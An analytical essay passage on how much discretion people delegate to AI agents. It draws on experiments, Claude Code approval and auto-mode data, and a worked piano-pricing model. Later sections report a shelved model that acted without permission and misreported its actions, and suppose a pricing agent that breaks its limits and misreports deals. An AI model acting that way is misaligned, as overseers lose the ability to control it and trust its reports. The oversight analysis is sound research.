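In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books for them. Anthropic's summary does not mention any choice over how much the agents could do alone.

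To test how well the agents captured their owners' preferences, Anthropic had participants rank ten books and compared their rankings with the agents'. After a five-minute chat, an agent put two books in the same order as its owner 61 per cent of the time. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but guessing would get half of the pairs right. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they had too little information about the people they represented.

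This gives people a practical reason to keep decisions that depend on their own tastes. A reader who wants to approve each swap may be guarding against the 39 per cent of comparisons that her agent gets wrong. In the chip game, by contrast, the AI had the exact value of each chip to its owner, so players had nothing to add about their own preferences.

### Services already on sale

Companies already sell agents that deal with other people on a customer's behalf, and *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists several. Pine AI negotiates bills and cancels subscriptions by phone. Google's "Ask for Me" calls small businesses to ask about prices and availability. Voice assistants from Qwen and Honor book restaurants and appointments, and 11x.ai runs sales campaigns for sales representatives.

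These services take over very different amounts of the decision. A customer who uses Google's service gets a list of prices and still chooses where to buy. A customer who has an agent negotiate her phone bill may be letting it accept a new contract. Someone could use the first every week and never try the second, so the number of people who use "AI agents" would be a poor measure of how much discretion people are willing to give them.

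The paper lists these products but gives no figures on how many people use them or what users allow them to do. A company's records could be more informative than a laboratory game if they showed what spending limits customers set, how often customers insisted on approving a deal, and how often they then refused it. Customers risk their own money, and many would make the same choice repeatedly.

Such records would need careful reading, because the design of a service affects what its customers appear to want. If an app asks for approval by default, a customer who leaves that setting alone may value the final say or may never have noticed the setting. Some software makes the choice explicit. Zhu and colleagues point to Claude Code, a programming assistant that can draw up a plan, ask before each edit or edit automatically. If a shopping agent had similar settings and charged slightly different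 fees for each, the company would learn how much its customers will pay to be asked first.

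## Does reluctance later give way to handing over too much?

An owner who hates letting a program price her piano may also wrongly believe that the program hardly underprices. Her desire for control raises the minimum price she sets, but her misplaced trust lowers it. She may therefore give the program too little discretion or too much, depending on which effect is stronger, and that can change as she gets used to the program.

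In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used "disuse" to describe relying on automation too little and "misuse" to describe relying on it too much. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) makes the similar point that people can lose out by rejecting a good algorithm, but also by deferring to one when they know something that contradicts it.

### When the floor is too low

The floor that maximises the owner's earnings equals the program's bias, b. She may not know b, so she has to rely on an estimate, b̂. If she also feels a cost k for each unit of discretion she grants, she will set a floor of

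f = √(b̂² + k).

She over-delegates if this is lower than b, which happens whenever

k < b² − b̂².

Suppose the program underprices by £300, so b is 0.3 and the best floor is £1,300. As before, let k be 0.05. If she thinks the program underprices by only £100, she sets the floor at √(0.01 + 0.05) = 0.245, or £1,245, and over-delegates. If she thinks it underprices by £250, she sets the floor at √(0.0625 + 0.05) = 0.335, or £1,335, and under-delegates, even though she still trusts the program too much. If she thinks it underprices by £200, her misplaced trust exactly offsets her taste for control, and she sets the best floor of £1,300.

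With the best floor, she loses £54 a sale on average. The table shows how much more she loses with the floors she would actually set.

| Underpricing she expects (true figure £300) | Floor with no taste for control | Extra loss | Floor with k = 0.05 | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | £36.00 | £1,224 | £1.60 |
| £100 | £1,100 | £9.33 | £1,245 | £0.85 |
| £250 | £1,250 | £0.71 | £1,335 | £0.39 |
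| £300 | £1,300 | None | Refuses the program | £29.33 |

An owner with no taste for control who wrongly believes the program is unbiased sets no price floor and loses an extra £36 a sale. The same belief costs an owner with a taste for control only £1.60, because she would never set the floor below £1,224 however much she trusted the program. This second owner loses most when she knows that the program underprices, because the underpricing and her discomfort at giving up control together lead her to refuse the program altogether.

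Reluctance therefore gives her some protection against trusting too much. But losing that reluctance won't by itself make her delegate too much. If k falls to zero while her estimate of the bias is right, her floor falls to £1,300 and stays there. She will delegate too much only if she also underestimates the bias or stops enforcing the limits she has set.

### Good early results

A program that underprices will often seem to work well. Suppose the owner sells several pianos through it, each within days, and never finds out that the buyers would have paid £300 more. Each quick sale may lower her estimate of the program's bias, even though underpricing would also produce quick sales. Participants in Anthropic's Project Deal were in a similar position, since they didn't notice when a weaker model bargained for them.

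In *The adoption of algorithmic decision-making agents over time*, Freisinger, Unfried and Schneider (2022) studied how people's use of an algorithm changes with experience. Their 474 online participants bet on whether crowdfunding projects would reach their funding goals. In each of seven rounds, participants saw three projects, chose whether to make the predictions themselves or use an AI system, and then got feedback.

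At first, participants were more willing to use the system if they knew others had used it successfully, or if it cost little to use. As the rounds went on, more people used it in every condition, and the differences between conditions shrank. Freisinger and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion seems to be temporary.

*Reducing algorithm aversion through experience* reports a similar change over 40 rounds in which people predicted whether a share price would rise or fall. They could use an algorithm that was right 70 per cent of the time, and they usually did much worse on their own. With feedback after every round, they became better at judging their own ability and used the algorithm more.

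In this experiment, reluctance could fade but couldn't turn into over-delegation. Someone who used the algorithm in all 40 rounds would be right about 28 times. Few people could match that by intuition, so delegating every round would not be too much. To detect over-delegation, an experiment must include decisions that people would make better than the algorithm.

People also rely less on an algorithm after it fails. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), participants were at first about as likely to adopt an algorithm's advice (57.7 per cent) as a human adviser's (56 per cent). By the seventh day of the game, the algorithm was about 16 percentage points ahead. After a failure that day, adoption of both fell to roughly its starting level.

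These participants seem to have been guided by recent results rather than blind trust. But a principal who relies on recent results will keep trusting a biased agent as long as its mistakes stay hidden, for example when nobody tells the owner what an underpriced piano was worth. Early results may matter most, since Freisinger and colleagues cite research in which early errors put people off an algorithm more than later ones did.

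Experience can also lead people to delegate less. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), 300 participants acted as sellers in two-seller markets. In each round, both sellers set a price from 0 to 5, and 60 computerised customers, who would pay up to 4, bought from the cheaper seller or split equally if the prices matched. Participants played five games of many rounds each. At the start of each game, one group could hand all their pricing to an algorithm for the whole game. A second group could have the algorithm recommend prices, which they could override, and a third group had no algorithm.

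The algorithm charges 4 if both sellers charged 4 in the previous round, which earns each of them 120. If the other seller undercuts it, it charges 1 until both have charged 1, then returns to 4. Between 45 and 86 per cent of participants used it, depending on the game and the group. Consistent with the work on adjustable forecasts, more people used it when they could override it. Use declined over the five games in both groups.

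Normann and colleagues attribute the decline partly to sellers who undercut the algorithm. Suppose a rival charges 3 whenever the algorithm charges 4, then matches its price of 1 in the next round. The rival earns 180 and then 30, an average of 105 a round, less than she would earn by cooperating. But the algorithm's user earns nothing and then 30, an average of 15. Someone who has lost money this way has good reason to stop delegating.

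The people an AI negotiator deals with may learn to exploit it, so its owner's trust could fall as well as rise. During a session of Zhu and colleagues' chip game, people used AI at a steady rate for offers but used it less over time for replies.

### Approvals that become automatic

An owner who insists on approving every price may stop reading the prices before she approves them. Psychologists call this automation complacency, in which a person overseeing a system that usually works checks it less carefully than she should.

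By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, long asked users to approve each command before it ran. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, users who reach this point keep formal authority while the software gains real authority.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most commands are probably safe, and a careful user would approve them too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

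Better evidence comes from a controlled test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the assistant. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this decline comes from comparing different people, and those who click fastest may also get through the most requests. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works poorly.

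Still, approval would be a weak safeguard even at a much higher checking rate than 13.6 per cent. Suppose the owner can approve or refuse each price proposed by the program that underprices by £300, and the price becomes £1,300 if she refuses. She loses £54 a sale if she checks every proposal and £90 if she checks none. If she checks only 13.6 per cent and approves the rest unread, she loses about £85, slightly more than the £83 she would lose by deciding alone. If the software enforced a minimum price of £1,300, she would lose only £54 without having to check anything.

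People may stay more alert when they have fewer and larger decisions to approve. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. Some of them may prefer another approach, but they must have read the plan to know that. This suggests that an owner would be a better check on the final price than on each message her program sends.

### From approving to watching

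Many people stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for people who had used it about 750 times.

But experienced users also interrupted the assistant more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the assistant starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the assistant, but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected something, so at least some of these users were following the work closely.

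The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. They leave about 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted. The data don't show how often the assistant goes wrong, so we can't tell whether this is too many. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which would need more interruptions even if the users paid no more attention than before.

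The comparison also doesn't separate changes in users over time from differences between users. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been keener on automation from the start. Some newcomers may also have kept Claude Code's default setting, which at the time was to ask for approval.

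Watching also works better for coding than it would for negotiation. A programmer can test code and discard it if it is bad, but an owner may already have a binding deal by the time she notices that her program has accepted £1,100 for the piano.

### Convenience and regret

Keeping control takes time, so it can be sensible to delegate just to save time. If checking proposals would gain an owner £36 a sale but take hours she values at £50, she is right not to check.

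People are more likely to make a mistake when a single click grants lasting permission. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of Claude Code users have at some point switched off approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands that control the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. As of June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run, which in practice lets the assistant do almost anything. Someone who writes such a rule to avoid a few interruptions may not realise how much they have handed over.

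In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) looked at how people feel when an agent completes a whole task without stopping. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech did five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. After each task, they rated the agent on several scales from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
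|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students objected. One admitted having told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought a person should have reviewed it. Like the owner who values control but underestimates the bias, this student wanted the final say but had given it to the agent in the instructions.

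Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent acted without authorisation even though it did the job well. Fehr and colleagues used the same term for regret about choosing to delegate, which could cost the principal money in their card game. The students lost nothing, because the email went to a test account.

The students' regret therefore doesn't show that they delegated so much that they gave up expected earnings. Some of the regret may also have been about the result rather than authorisation, because the email had the lowest rating for success. The study had 20 students, who all did the tasks in the same order, so it can't show whether they cared most that the email was irreversible or that another person would read it. But they didn't want to approve everything. They least wanted the agent to ask first for the assignment check, even though it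 had the highest stakes, probably because the agent only gave them advice that they could verify before submitting anything.

A piano program that accepts an offer is more like the email, since it commits the owner to a deal with another person. Seeing the offer first would help only if she could tell whether it was good. Pochampally and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Virk and Liu in which non-programmers often missed critical flaws in AI-generated data analyses, even after a warning that the AI made mistakes.

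### Letting the machine do the cheating

People sometimes shift blame by delegating an unfair choice to another person. They may also give a machine more discretion to avoid asking openly for something dishonest.

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested how people instruct machines when cheating earns them more money. Scientific American reports that the 13 experiments involved thousands of participants. In some, people earned more by reporting a higher die roll than they got, and in others by under-reporting their income in a tax game.

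According to the abstract of *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, an earlier version of the paper, people asked for more cheating when they could train the machine on examples or set it a general goal instead of telling it exactly what to do. This happened whether they chose to delegate or had to. Someone who would never type "report a six when I roll a two" may be willing to ask a machine to earn as much as possible.

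According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the machines were also often more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. A human agent's refusal to lie limits what a principal can gain by giving vague instructions, and that limit may disappear when the agent is a machine.

This kind of delegation needn't be a financial mistake for the principal, because cheating raises her earnings at other people's expense. But suppose the owner tells her program to get the best price it can, and it assures a buyer that a cracked soundboard is undamaged. She gains until the buyer discovers the crack and demands a refund. If she didn't allow for that risk, she gave the program more discretion than was good for her.

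These findings show that people use vague instructions to get dishonest results, but not that they give machines wider discretion in order to avoid responsibility. Researchers could test the second claim by letting participants choose between a precise instruction and a vague one that earn them the same amount, and seeing whether more choose the vague one when cheating pays.

### Better systems and worse ones

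Handing over more can be right if the system has improved. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic argues that people still give the assistant less freedom than it can handle. If so, many experienced users who approve its actions automatically used to delegate too little and are now correcting that.

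Asking people for fewer approvals can also be justified when an automated check works better. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many Claude Code users. In this mode, another program reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. When Anthropic ran the program on the commands from the test with 1,053 people, it blocked 89 per cent of them, including 800 that the testers had approved, and missed only 6 that the testers had caught.

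Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Flagged sessions aren't typical, and people who used auto mode may have been doing different work. Even so, a tired user could plausibly be safer handing more decisions to software. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

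An AI negotiator would need a different check from auto mode's, which covers actions that are destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own systems. Auto mode doesn't have to assess whether £1,400 is a good price for a piano. A program that enforced a minimum price could stop the worst deals, but someone would still have to set it.

Caution can also be right, even with new and capable systems. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The Standard's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*, a Reuters report, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model went ahead with tasks without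 asking users for permission and sometimes misreported what it had done.

The model whose release OpenAI scrapped was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Jain describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and stopping it from giving up when it meets an obstacle. Someone who judged this model only by the tasks it completed could therefore have trusted it too much.

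Jain also said that the model was worse than its predecessor at being honest about its actions and staying within its authority. If OpenAI had released it, a user who had good reason to trust the older model could have delegated too much simply by delegating as much as before. Experience with one version of an AI negotiator may therefore be a poor basis for deciding how much to delegate to the next.

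The piano calculations assume the program can't go below its floor. If a program that underprices by £300 ignored a £1,300 floor in one sale out of ten, the owner's average loss would rise only from £54 to £57.60. But this assumes it does nothing worse than charge the price it would have charged without a floor. A program that also promised free delivery overseas could cost her much more, and if it then misreported the deal, she might not find out in time to stop using it.

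### Learning or complacency?

No study appears to have followed the same people from under-delegation to over-delegation. Freisinger and colleagues observed the same participants using an algorithm more over time, and Normann and colleagues observed theirs using one less, but neither experiment established that people started by delegating too little and ended by delegating too much. Anthropic's records of experienced users cover many sessions but don't show how much freedom each user should have given the AI.

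Researchers can't tell learning from complacency by a fall in the number of approvals, because both lead people to check less. They would need to know how good the agent was and see whether people adjusted to it. For instance, they could have owners sell many pianos, some through a program that underprices by £100 and others through one that underprices by £300. After some sales, they would show the owners what the buyer would have paid. Owners who were learning would come to set clearly higher price floors for the program that underprices by £300, while complacent owners would lower their floors about equally for both.

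The researchers could then make the better program more biased without warning. Owners who were still paying attention to the results would raise their floors again.

To study approvals, the researchers could plant several bad deals at random points for each owner, some costing her £20 and others £400. An owner who had learnt where checking matters might let the £20 mistakes through but would still catch the £400 ones. If she had become complacent, she would miss more of both over time. The researchers would also have to count the time she saved, because an owner who loses £2 a sale by checking less but gains an hour she would rather spend elsewhere hasn't handed over too much.
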